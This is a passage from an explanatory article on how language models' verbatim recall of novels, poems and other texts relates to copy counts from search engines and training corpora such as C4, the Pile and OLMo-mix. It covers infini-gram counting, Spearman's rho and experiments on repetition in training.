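The researchers chose poets whose work was available online, but ChatGPT still failed to recite about 70% of the poems. Some presence on the web was therefore not enough for recall. Pythia recited none of the poems, which matches its poor results on novels. When asked for a poem by Emily Dickinson, it repeated one sentence about not being sure what it would have done.

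The wording of the prompt made a large difference. PaLM invented a patriotic poem when given only "I, too, sing America", the opening of a poem by Langston Hughes, but produced the real one when the prompt also named Hughes. A model can therefore score low on one prompt even if it has stored the text. *GhazalBench* (2026) focuses on such cues, varying the hints of meaning and wording that lead a model to a particular line in Persian ghazals and Shakespeare's sonnets.

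Whether a chatbot recites a text also depends on what its developers allow. By July 2023, ChatGPT sometimes refused on copyright grounds to recite a poem it had recited before. Even two runs on the same day recovered different sets of poems.

D'Souza and Mimno tested whether facts about the poets predicted recall, but didn't count copies or search hits. The best predictor was inclusion in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard teaching collection. The length of a poet's Wikipedia page, their measure of public prominence, was a weaker predictor, and it was not significant once they included every edition of the anthology and finer categories of race and gender. An anthology can raise both a poem's reputation and the number of websites that reproduce it, so either could explain the result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had probably memorised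 41% of a selection of poems from two large poetry websites.

### Newer models and other measures of popularity

Studies of newer models mostly use measures of popularity other than search hits. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, measured how many words of a book a model would reproduce verbatim and found a significant correlation with indicators of the book's popularity. *RECAP* (2025) reports a slight positive relationship between a book's sales and how closely a model's output matched its text, but warns that differences in book length may have affected the result. Srivastava and colleagues left a comparison with how often their passages appear in training data to a future version of their paper.

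*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) found a similarly modest link outside literature, in a system that recommends news by generating article titles. The logarithm of how often a title was referenced had a correlation of 0.30 with verbatim memorisation and 0.33 with approximate memorisation. These correlations are based on values rather than ranks, so they aren't directly comparable with ρ. Title length had almost no relationship with verbatim memorisation.

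The broadest test of recent models, in Nikolić's *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), covers 56 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice*. Each model was given fragments of 4 to 24 words and had to supply the next word. Nikolić ranked the texts by each model's accuracy and compared the rankings for every pair of models. The rank correlation (ρ) averaged 0.906, and the lowest for any pair was 0.603.

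Agreement this close suggests that GPT-4's preferences in 2023 were not peculiar to one company's model. It also limits how much the correlation with hit counts could differ between models. If hit counts correlated at ρ = 0.7 with one model's ranking of these texts, they would correlate at 0.33 or higher with the ranking of any model that agreed with the first at 0.906. Nikolić didn't count hits, so the actual correlations are unknown.

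Nikolić attributes the agreement to every developer training on the same famous texts in roughly the same proportions. On four obscure recent works, the average ρ between models was only 0.428. But four texts are too few for a reliable comparison, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The models may also agree because some famous texts are easier to predict. Legal documents and scripture repeat set phrases, so a model could guess the next word correctly more often in the United Nations Charter than in *Moby-Dick*, even if it had seen both equally often.

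## How are copies counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The correlations between hits and recall described so far all use the counts that Chang and colleagues collected in 2023 from Google, Bing, C4 and the Pile. Google and Bing estimate how many pages match a string on a web that keeps changing. C4 and the Pile are fixed, so searching an index of either can return an exact count that other researchers can reproduce. Even an exact count depends on the string's length and formatting, and on the corpus searched.

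### Search engine estimates

Google says the total its search interface reports is an estimate and may not be accurate. Microsoft warns that Bing's total may change from one request to the next (*Paging search results*, in the documentation for Bing's interface).

Google users had noticed that excluding a word from a search sometimes raised the reported total, even though an exclusion can only remove pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google's Results Number Doesn't Make Sense To Searchers* (2010) quotes Matt Cutts of Google explaining that the exclusion makes the engine go deeper into its lists of matching pages. The total therefore depended partly on how far the engine had searched. Google may have changed its method since 2010, but it still calls the number an estimate.

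Large estimates are also hard to check, because a search engine may not show all the pages in its estimate. In *Why is Bing search API not returning correct number of results?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user called jamesh reported an estimate of 4,360,000 matches for one query, but six successive requests returned 130 results in total. This is a single report, and the other pages may exist, but the user had no way to find out.

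*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can name who wrote a scientific paper, provides better evidence. To find out whether highly cited papers are also more common on the web, the team searched Google for each paper's title and authors in quotation marks and got valid results for 5,179 papers. The table shows six of their thirteen citation groups. The last column leaves out the highest fifth of the hit counts in each group.

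| Citations | Mean hits | Median hits | Mean without the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 197,239 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 17–32 | 395 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 65–128 | 414 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 257–512 | 192 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 287 | 10 | 46.5 |
| More than 4,096 | 1,415 | 182 | 282.3 |

The least-cited papers have by far the highest mean. More than half of it comes from one uncited paper, H. White's "Is this tragic or comic", which has 49.3 million hits. Zhong and colleagues think such short queries match many unrelated pages. Without the top fifth, the means stay close to three up to about 128 citations and rise with citations above that. Google hits distinguished famous papers from the rest but did little to rank the others. If the same is true of novels, this may be another reason the 2023 correlations were weaker for newer books, which have fewer copies on the web.

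The 2023 hit counts are probably less erratic than these. A ten-word string, such as "He bent and pulled the ring of the trapdoor, which" from *Harry Potter*, is much less likely to match an unrelated page than a five-word title. The published Google averages also range from 41 for *A Game of Thrones* to 3,074 for *Harry Potter*, so an error of a factor of two or three would not reverse the order of those two books. For books from before 1928, Google and Bing gave nearly the same correlations as C4, whose text doesn't change. Estimation error therefore probably didn't create the association, although it could easily reorder books with similar hit counts.

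The Bing searches can no longer be repeated because Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025. It now directs customers to a service that feeds web results to AI agents. An earlier version of the API closed in May 2011, according to *Webometric Research with the Bing Search API 2.0*, which examined the version that replaced it as a source of research data. Google's search API is still running, but it is closed to new customers and is due to shut down on January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page. An existing customer could rerun the 5,710 Google searches in a day for about $28.

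Google's replacement, described in its announcement *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, searches up to 50 chosen websites. Customers who need the whole web have to contact Google. Researchers can still collect Google hit counts through another company, as Zhong and colleagues did with BrightData, but these are the same kind of estimate.

### How a corpus index counts

For a fixed corpus, a program can count every match. Several recent studies use infini-gram, a search tool that Liu, Min and colleagues introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). The tool uses a suffix array, which can count strings of any length without storing a list of every n-gram and its count. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, such a list would take up 28 terabytes for 5-grams alone, and more for longer n-grams.

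A suffix is the part of a text that runs from a given word to the end. "To be or not to be" has six words and therefore six suffixes. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Row | Suffix | Position of its first word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 |
| 3 | not to be | 4 |
| 4 | or not to be | 3 |
| 5 | to be | 5 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 |

Each occurrence of "to be" in the text starts a suffix, and sorting puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Those that begin with "to be" are in rows 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. The right-hand column shows that these suffixes start at the fifth word and the first word, respectively.

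The suffix array stores only that column, 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, because the program can look up the words in the original text. To find where a block starts, the program checks the middle row, works out which half contains the start, and repeats this on that half. It finds the end the same way. Each search takes about three steps for six rows and only about forty for 1.4 trillion. Infini-gram sorts numbered tokens instead of words, but the method is the same. Liu and colleagues report that counting an n-gram in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

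infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists the corpora that anyone can search this way, including C4, the Pile and the training data of OLMo-2, a later family of models from the makers of OLMo. C4 comes to 198 billion tokens in this index, although Dodge and colleagues reported 156 billion for what is nearly the same number of documents. The two counts divide the text into tokens differently. A run of ten tokens in one study may therefore be longer or shorter than a run of ten in another, and both may differ from the ten-word strings of 2023.

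Infini-gram counts occurrences, while a search engine counts pages. A web page that prints a song's chorus four times adds four to an infini-gram count and at most one to a Google count. The difference is small for a random sentence from a novel, which usually occurs once per copy, but it can be large for songs, refrains and prayers. The number of occurrences is closer to what a model trains on.

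### How long the string should be

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested how the length of a string affects its count in OLMo-mix, the main training corpus of OLMo-2. The strings came from twelve passages in the middles of six public-domain novels. Each started at six words and grew one word at a time to forty. Most passages kept the same count throughout. A few lost about nine-tenths of their matches after 25 words, and one had none left by the tenth word. A paragraph of 140 words usually had no matches.

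Nik Khah takes the steady counts as a sign that most matches are in full copies of the books, since a short quotation would stop matching once the search string extended past the end of the quotation. But long excerpts would also produce steady counts, and twelve passages is a small sample. A paragraph with a count of zero may still appear in hundreds of slightly different copies, because one different line break or quotation mark anywhere in 140 words prevents an exact match.

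A string that is too short matches text unrelated to the work. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched several large corpora for songs and books. In a corpus with a cutoff of December 2024, they found at least one five-word match for 98.6% of 4,663 works, some of which came out after the cutoff. About a fifth of the words in The Weeknd's song *Red Terror*, for example, belonged to matches of seven words or more, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

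Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words as a compromise, because shorter strings may turn up in unrelated books and longer ones are more likely to include a small difference between copies. The ten-word strings used in 2023 are at the lower end of this range.

### Capitals, punctuation and altered words

An exact search treats "Don't" with a straight apostrophe and "Don’t" with a curly one as different strings. A normalised search first converts the query and the corpus to a common form, for example by lowercasing letters, removing punctuation and replacing line breaks with spaces. It finds more copies, but it needs an index of the converted text. The indexes in these studies keep the original formatting, so their counts are minimums.

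Capitalization can change the number of matches a lot. Zhong and colleagues searched the OLMo-2 data for each paper's title together with its first author's name. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, they found an average of 661 matches when only the first word of the title was capitalized, as in "Attention is all you need", and 18 when every word was. In RedPajama, capitalizing every word lowered the average from 85 to 1.9.

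Even the higher averages depend on a few papers. One paper had 37,453 matches, which adds about 280 to the average of 661, while the median was 4.5. Zhong and colleagues concluded that corpus counts are too unstable to measure how common a paper is, and used citations instead.

That conclusion applies less to sentences from novels, because nearly every edition capitalises a sentence the same way, while paper titles are commonly written in two styles. Where several forms are common, a researcher can count each one and add the counts. For the most-cited papers, adding the second form would have raised the average by less than 3%, so most of the instability came from choosing the rarer form.

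Infini-gram can miss copies of a famous sentence that are printed in quotation marks, which is how people usually quote. It finds only matches that begin and end where a token does, and its tokens include the space before a word, so "It" after a space is a different token from "It" directly after an opening quotation mark. Starting the search string at the second word avoids this problem. A later version of the tool, described in *Infini-gram mini* (2025), also avoids it by indexing the raw bytes of the text instead of tokens.

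Neither exact nor normalised matching finds a copy with a changed word. For another part of the study, Nik Khah altered a word or two in each of twelve famous lines to create sentences that should not exist anywhere. Two of the twelve were already in the corpus, because people had written the line that way. A famous line can circulate in several versions, and a count of the correct version misses the others.

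### When a zero is real

A search can return nothing either because the corpus doesn't contain the string or because the search failed. Infini-gram's makers can't guarantee that every request will succeed, and advise users to catch errors and retry. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is certainly in the corpus. If that search returned zero, the program discarded the batch.

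This check detects a broken connection or a badly formed request, but not a problem with a particular string. In Nik Khah's samples, 62 sentences had no matches in OLMo-mix, although Nik Khah is sure the corpus contains many copies of the novels they came from. The copies probably format those sentences differently from the Project Gutenberg text used for the queries. One search with no matches is therefore poor evidence that a book is missing. Ten such searches, using sentences from ten different parts of the book, would be much better evidence.

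Searches that combine two strings, like those of Zhong and colleagues, can also return zero when matches exist. By default, infini-gram counts a title and a name as a match only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If either occurs more than 50,000 times, the tool examines a random 50,000 of the documents and estimates the total. Its makers warn that because of this sampling, even a search for "birds" and "oil" together may return zero. Counts of a single string don't use sampling.

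### Measuring how much of a work is present

Counting a few strings can't show how much of a work a corpus contains. A song's chorus may occur in hundreds of documents and its second verse in none. Jha and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of a work's words that belong to a matching run of at least N words:

coverage(N) = (words inside any matching run of N or more words) / (all words in the work)

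Suppose a song has 200 words and a corpus contains only the first 30 and the last 30, each as an unbroken run. Coverage at N = 25 is 60/200, or 30%. Coverage ignores repetition, so a thousand more copies of the first run would leave it at 30%. The team therefore also counted occurrences at each point in the work and added them up over all documents. They kept the original capitals, spacing and punctuation, so both measures are minimums too.

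For Rick Astley's *Never Gonna Give You Up*, coverage was 94.2% at five words and 56.4% at 25 words in a corpus used in the later training of OLMo 3. The matches came from at least 147 documents, including a Python program and a restaurant review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A search limited to lyrics websites would have missed these copies, even though a model trains on them like any others.

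Coverage can also grow quickly. Morgan Wallen released the song *Smile* on December 31, 2024, and the Common Crawl snapshot for January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in runs of 50 words or more. Some of these runs occurred at least 10,000 times. A search for any distinctive line a month earlier would have returned almost no hits, so search results from 2026 are weak evidence of what a model saw in 2023.

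### The same sentence in two corpora

A count can depend as much on the corpus as on the string. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, according to infini-gram's documentation. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page gives 893,632 for the January 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and 3,202,538 for DCLM, another large web corpus. The Common Crawl snapshot is more than six times the size of RedPajama but has fewer than half as many matches.

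Differences in the totals would not affect a rank correlation if every string's count changed by the same factor. Nik Khah tested this by counting 747 sentences from the middles of the six novels in both OLMo-mix and the Pile. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. The ratio of OLMo-mix copies to Pile copies was less than one half at the tenth percentile and twelve at the ninetieth.

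Most of this variation is between books. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and ten times in the Pile. One from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred five times in OLMo-mix and fourteen times in the Pile. A researcher would therefore rank *Moby Dick* far above Sherlock Holmes using OLMo-mix and slightly below it using the Pile.

The Pile and the web may still rank other books similarly, despite the low correlation. The six novels are all old, famous and widely copied, and their sentences mostly have tens of copies, so there are few large differences that could show up in both corpora. The 571 books in the 2023 study vary much more in popularity. For those published before 1928, GPT-4's scores had correlations of 0.71 with C4 and 0.84 with the Pile. Given these figures, the two sets of hit counts must have a correlation of at least 0.21 with each other,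 and the real value is probably much higher. Nik Khah also found better agreement on twelve famous lines, all of which were more common in OLMo-mix than in the Pile.

So one public corpus can stand in for another to check whether *Alice* has more copies than an obscure prize nominee, but it is a poor substitute for judging which of two classics, or which of two sentences in them, appeared more often in a model's training data. Nik Khah used the disagreement between the corpora's counts to look for effects of exposure on models trained on each corpus, and found only a faint one.

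### From a public corpus to a model's training data

Hit counts from C4 or the Pile apply to a model such as GPT-4 only as far as OpenAI's training data resembled those corpora. If OpenAI had removed the same share of copies of every text, the ranking of texts by number of copies would stay the same. But the usual steps in preparing training data affect some texts much more than others, which can change the ranking.

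Deduplication can even reverse which of two texts has more copies. If 1,000 websites carry identical copies of one novel and 200 reviews each quote the same sentence from another, a developer who deletes duplicate pages keeps one copy of the first novel and all 200 reviews. Deleting repeated strings of 50 tokens or more, as Lee and colleagues did, would also leave the quoted sentence in place if it was shorter than that. A search of the original web would still return far more hits for the first novel.

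Developers also filter web text by quality and content. Zhong and colleagues note that heavy filtering of Common Crawl makes a model's training text substantially different from the raw crawl, in ways outsiders can't see. C4's obscenity rule could remove the full text of a novel but keep quotations from it on other pages.

Repeated passes over some sources, such as the Gutenberg books in the Pile, also increase exposure without adding matches. Even the index of a model's own corpus can be incomplete. OLMo-2's developers finished its training on a separate, smaller mixture of text, and the OLMo-mix index that Nik Khah used doesn't cover it. Infini-gram has another index, named after the finished 13B chat model, with about 35 billion more tokens. The added text is less than 1% of the total, but it could contain a large share of a book's copies.

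Private book collections are the hardest gap in the counts to estimate, because a developer may train on purchased, licensed or pirated books that no search engine covers. One extra copy barely changes the rank of a book with thousands of copies on the web, but for a novel with no search hits, it may be the only copy the model trained on.

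## What does a rank correlation between hits and recall show?

Hit counts range from zero to thousands, and a search engine's estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Spearman's ρ suits these counts because it uses only their order. It is 1 if books with more hits always have higher recall, −1 if they always have lower recall, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

### Calculating ρ for four books

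To calculate ρ for n books, a researcher ranks them by hits, ranks them again by recall, and takes the difference d between each book's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The formula is exact only if there are no ties, meaning that no two books have the same number of hits or the same recall score. Chang and colleagues give the figures for these four books.

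| Book | Google hits | Rank | GPT-4 recall | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 3,074 | 1 | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 2,590 | 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* | 1,100 | 3 | 0.61 | 3 | 0 |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 279 | 4 | 0.54 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

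The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points are to a straight line. For these four books it is also 0.80. If Google had overestimated the hits for *Harry Potter* tenfold, at 30,740, the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.19, because one enormous value would outweigh the other three. ρ would stay at 0.8, because *Harry Potter* already had the most hits. Taking logarithms of the hits would also reduce the influence of large values, but zero has no logarithm, and some obscure novels may have no hits at all.

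### How much could be chance?

A rank correlation across four books is weak evidence that hits and recall are related. Four recall scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so unrelated hits and scores would produce a correlation this high one time in six.

For larger samples, a common approximation is Fisher's method. It converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a random error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. For the roughly 91 books from before 1928, GPT-4's ρ with Google hits was 0.74, which gives z = 0.95 with an error of 0.107. Adding and subtracting 1.96 errors and converting back to ρ gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.82. For the roughly 480 newer books, where ρ was 0.37, the interval is 0.29 to 0.44.

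So sampling error can't account for the difference between old and new books. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these intervals show, though, because they assume the books are independent random draws. The team took the books from existing lists, and some share an author, such as *Emma* and *Pride and Prejudice*.

A difference between correlations can also vanish when the sample changes. In another part of their study, Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much time passes within a passage and correlated its answers with human estimates. For the tenth of books that GPT-4 recalled best, ρ was 0.50 (interval 0.25 to 0.72), and for the worst-recalled tenth it was 0.27 (interval −0.02 to 0.59). When they compared the best and worst fifths instead, the values were 0.47 and 0.46.

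Suppose someone picks two of the older novels at random and guesses that GPT-4 has better recall of the one with more Google hits. If hits and recall follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) after suitable rescaling, a ρ of 0.74 means that the guess is right about 77% of the time. For newer novels, where ρ is 0.37, it is right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

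### Ties and noise in the recall scores

A score based on 100 passages can only be a whole percentage. About 400 of the newer books scored between 0% and 7%, so they share only eight possible scores. Researchers usually give tied books the average of the ranks they occupy, so five books tied for third to seventh place would each get rank 5.

The short formula doesn't work when many scores are tied. If a model scored zero on every book, the formula would give a ρ of exactly 0.5, although identical scores contain no information about the order of the books. An ordinary Pearson correlation calculated on the ranks is correctly undefined in that case, and it gives the same answer as the short formula when there are no ties.

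Sampling noise is a bigger problem. If GPT-4 could supply 2% of all the names in a novel, its score on 100 random passages would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points, so two novels it recalls equally well could rank hundreds of places apart.

Noise like this pulls ρ towards zero. If the true recall rates of the newer novels also differ from one another by about 1.4 points, half the variation in their scores would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.52 would come out at about 0.37. Noise affects the classics much less, because their scores go up to 98%, while the typical sampling error at their average score of 24% is about four points.

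### A narrow range of hits

A correlation also shrinks when the books have similar numbers of hits. If one novel has 2,000 hits and another has 20, the difference in copies may outweigh everything else that affects recall, but if they have 25 and 20, other influences and counting errors matter more.

A standard correction for this assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. Applied to the logarithm of hits, it predicts that a correlation of 0.74 would fall to 0.48 among books with half the spread. The spread would have to be a little over a third of the original to lower the correlation to 0.37 alone. Noise could account for the rest of the drop, since half the spread combined with the noise described above would give about 0.34.

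The weaker correlation for newer novels therefore doesn't show that copies matter less for them. A narrower range of hits and noisier scores could weaken the correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same. It is unclear whether the range is narrower. The three newer books with published Google averages, *Harry Potter*, *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, go from 41 to 3,074 hits, a wider range than that of the three older books. But all three are famous, and most of the other newer novels may have close to zero hits.

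### One famous line

A single famous line can move a book far up a ranking by average hits. If nine of a book's ten strings have 10 hits each and the tenth is a famous line with 5,000, the average is 509. A book with 400 hits for every string would rank lower, even though its strings are forty times as common as nine of the first book's ten.

The recall score treats all passages equally, so a famous line that raises a book's average hit count may help a model with only one of the 100 passages in the test. A median would avoid this distortion, since the first book's median is 10 hits and the second's is 400. Averaging the logarithms would also work, giving about 19 hits for the first book after converting back. Ranking the books doesn't remove the distortion, because it is already in the averages being ranked.

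### Combining old and new books

The table sets GPT-4's values for the two periods beside the combined ones from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source of hits | Before 1928 | After 1928 | All books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Bing | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| C4 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The Pile | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The combined value is between the other two in every row, but that isn't guaranteed. A combined correlation can be strong even when there is none within either group, as these invented figures show.

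| Invented book | Hits | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 900 | 40% |
| Old B | 800 | 20% |
| Old C | 700 | 50% |
| Old D | 600 | 30% |
| New E | 40 | 4% |
| New F | 30 | 2% |
| New G | 20 | 5% |
| New H | 10 | 3% |

ρ is exactly 0 among the four old books and among the four new ones, but 0.76 for all eight together. The whole correlation comes from the old books having both more hits and higher recall. Any other difference between old and new books, such as a developer adding a collection of public-domain books to the training data, could produce the same result.

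Much of the correlation in the real data could come from the difference between classics and newer books. If all 91 classics ranked above all 480 newer books in both hits and recall, with no correlation inside either group, the combined ρ would be 0.40. Adding the correlations between Google hits and recall inside each group would raise it to about 0.62. The actual value is 0.54, presumably because newer books such as *Harry Potter* outrank many classics. Almost all of the increase from 0.40 to 0.62 comes from the newer books. The classics occupy such a small part of the full ranking that their own correlation of 0.74 adds less than 0.01.

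GPT-4's correlations are positive within each group, so they don't depend on combining the two. The evidence from the open models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues give only combined values for them, and the highest, for Mixtral, is about 0.31. All of their models did better on public-domain books, so a difference between old and new books could account for most or all of that correlation.

Splitting the books at 1928 leaves other groups mixed together. GPT-4 recalled science fiction and fantasy far better than other modern fiction, and those novels may also have more hits. But there are only about twenty of them, and even if they ranked highest in both hits and recall, the difference between them and the other newer books would contribute only about 0.12 to ρ, so it can't explain all of the 0.37.

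### Why the Pile has both the highest and the lowest values

Fisher's method gives intervals for the Pile's correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 for older books and 0.12 to 0.29 for newer ones. The gap between the Pile and Google is unlikely to be due to chance, though only narrowly so for the older books.

The Pile contains Project Gutenberg, which has nearly all the classics. The Pile's Gutenberg portion has about 28,600 books, calculated from the sizes that Gao and colleagues report. Since nearly every classic has a copy there, that copy can't explain why some classics rank above others. The differences must come mostly from additional copies, in other editions, anthologies and quotations.

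The Pile probably has many such copies. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough computer memory to deduplicate the whole corpus, so they removed near-duplicates only within two web collections, where 26% and 28% of documents were duplicates. If the pirated collection Books3 has five editions of *Alice*, all five remain, along with the Gutenberg text. Nik Khah counted ten or more copies of single sentences from classics, which is consistent with this. Publishers reissue the classics that people buy, so the number of editions may be a good guide to how often a classic appears in any large collection of books, including any that OpenAI used. Counting the matches in each part of the Pile separately would test this. If editions explain the Pile's higher correlation for older books, that correlation should drop to about C4's level when only web pages are counted.

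For a newer novel, the Pile may have one full copy or none, and the year of publication strongly affects which. Jia and Nagaraj found that books from 2000 to 2019 make up almost 80% of Books3, and that 2013 and 2014 alone account for almost 14%. A forgotten thriller from 2013 could therefore have more matches than a well-known novel from 1955. Quotations on web pages would help correct the ranking, but the Pile has fewer of those pages. Its Common Crawl portion has about 56 billion tokens, compared with C4's 156 billion. Counts of zero, one or two also produce many ties, and a single scanning error in the search string can reduce a count of one to zero.

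If GPT-4's recall of newer novels depended mainly on whether they were in Books3, Pile matches should have predicted it better than web hits did. The low correlation is evidence against that, but not against Books3 having some effect. Jia and Nagaraj estimated that inclusion raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. That is less than the sampling error in one book's score, which is about three points at GPT-4o's average accuracy of 11%. For the most popular books, those with over 1,000 Goodreads reviews, they estimated a negative effect, which they found puzzling. If the effect is positive for obscure books and absent or negative for famous ones, it would add little to the correlation between Pile matches and recall.

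### What ρ leaves out

A high ρ doesn't show whether a model needs ten copies of a text or ten thousand to start recalling it. If every count in the four-book example were a hundred times smaller, *Alice* would have about 26 hits instead of 2,590, but ρ would still be 0.8 because the ranking would be the same.

ρ also leaves out the shape of the relationship. *The Hunger Games* has 92 Google hits and *A Game of Thrones* has 41, and GPT-4 recalled the first 21 points better. *Anne of Green Gables* has three times as many hits as *The Hunger Games* but scored only 6 points higher. Recall might rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, or jump at some threshold and then level off. As long as it never falls, ρ would be 1 in either case, apart from ties and noise. Finding the shape requires a plot of recall against copies, preferably true copy counts.

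ρ also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a modest correlation can accompany a large difference. Across all the books, the correlation between GPT-4's recall and its error in guessing the year of publication was −0.37, so errors tended to be smaller for books it recalled better. Chang and colleagues report an average error of 0.6 years for the best-recalled tenth of books and 14.5 years for the worst-recalled tenth.

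Swapping the two columns doesn't change ρ, so ρ can't show whether copies cause recall or recall causes copies. Dates can sometimes rule out the second possibility. C4's pages come from April 2019, years before GPT-4, so none of the copies there are GPT-4 output posted online. Popularity could still be a confounder, and no calculation on the two columns of ranks can rule that out.

### The other use of ρ in memorisation research

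Some studies instead use Spearman's ρ to compare the probabilities a model gives to words with how often those words follow each other in its training corpus. A simple n-gram estimate divides one count by another. If a corpus contains "had a little" 1,000 times and "lamb" follows it 300 times, the estimated probability of "lamb" after that phrase is 0.3. Researchers do this for many words, then correlate the estimates with the model's probabilities. These studies rank words or phrases instead of whole books.

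In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) call this correlation "distributional memorization". They tested Pythia models against the Pile, the models' training corpus. Besides ordinary n-grams, they looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They divided the number of documents containing both phrases by the number of times the question phrase occurred. For trivia questions and three-word phrases, ρ was above 0.35. They found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics.

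These values aren't comparable with the 0.74 for novels and Google hits, and they don't measure recitation. A model's probabilities can be close to the corpus frequencies simply because it has learned which words commonly go together. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) showed this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They used sentences that the models couldn't have memorised, having checked that none were in the training data. Three simple measures still explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

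The matched phrases are also short. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated each probability from the longest preceding run of tokens that occurs in the corpus. For trivia questions, that run was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases and longer than eight in 1.3%, whereas extraction tests commonly require a model to reproduce 50 tokens in a row. As Pythia's training continued, the correlation rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell slightly, but most of the improvement in trivia accuracy came after the peak.

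## Does repeating a text in training make a model recite it?

Repeating a text in training does increase verbatim recall, according to several teams that trained models on corpora with different numbers of copies. How many copies a model needs is much less certain. For some 8-billion-parameter models, 16 copies had a measurable effect on exact recall, while a 3-billion-parameter model failed to recite most passages even after 128 copies. Unlike the rank correlations for GPT-4, these experiments use a true copy count for each text and can show what causes recall.

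### Counting copies in known corpora

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how recall varies with copy count in GPT-Neo, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no strings with hundreds of copies. The team therefore sorted strings into narrow groups by copy count, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 strings of each length from each group. The lengths ran from 50 to 500 tokens, for a total of about 500,000 strings. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each string, and the string counted as recalled only if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly.

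Between 2 and 900 copies, the share of strings that the model completed rose log-linearly, by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the copy count. Going from 400 copies to 800 therefore raised the share about as much as going from 10 to 20. The model completed only a small share of the strings that had just a few copies.

To see how much of this was guessing, the team gave the same strings to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, common phrases or the same few tokens repeated. The 40% comes from a sample that the team deliberately filled with repeated strings. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

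Recall also depended on model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size raised recall by 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the strings when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Saying that a model recites a text after 100 copies therefore means little without the model's size and the prompt's length.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often a model produces a training string without a prompt. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 or on OpenWebText, a smaller public collection of web pages. They counted the copies of every 100-character string in the training data, generated a large amount of text and checked how often each string appeared in the output.

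The models generated strings with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as strings with one copy. A model that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would generate them only ten times as often. The rate therefore grew roughly with the cube of the copy count over this range, which is a slope of 3 on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kandpal and colleagues themselves report only that the slope was above 1 for every model. Even so, the models generated repeated strings less often than the strings occur in the training data, and almost never generated strings with one copy.

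Doubling the number of passes over the training data made the 117-million-parameter model generate training strings about three times as often, whatever their copy count. With a slope of 3, doubling a string's copies should multiply the rate by eight. The effects may differ because another pass repeats all the data, so no string gains a larger share of the training. Strings with many copies may also be easier to generate for other reasons.

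Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, like the airline advertisements. A model can partly predict such formulaic text from similar pages. The two 2022 studies did not control which strings had many copies, so their curves probably mix the effect of repetition with the effect of the kind of text that gets repeated.

### Training on deduplicated text

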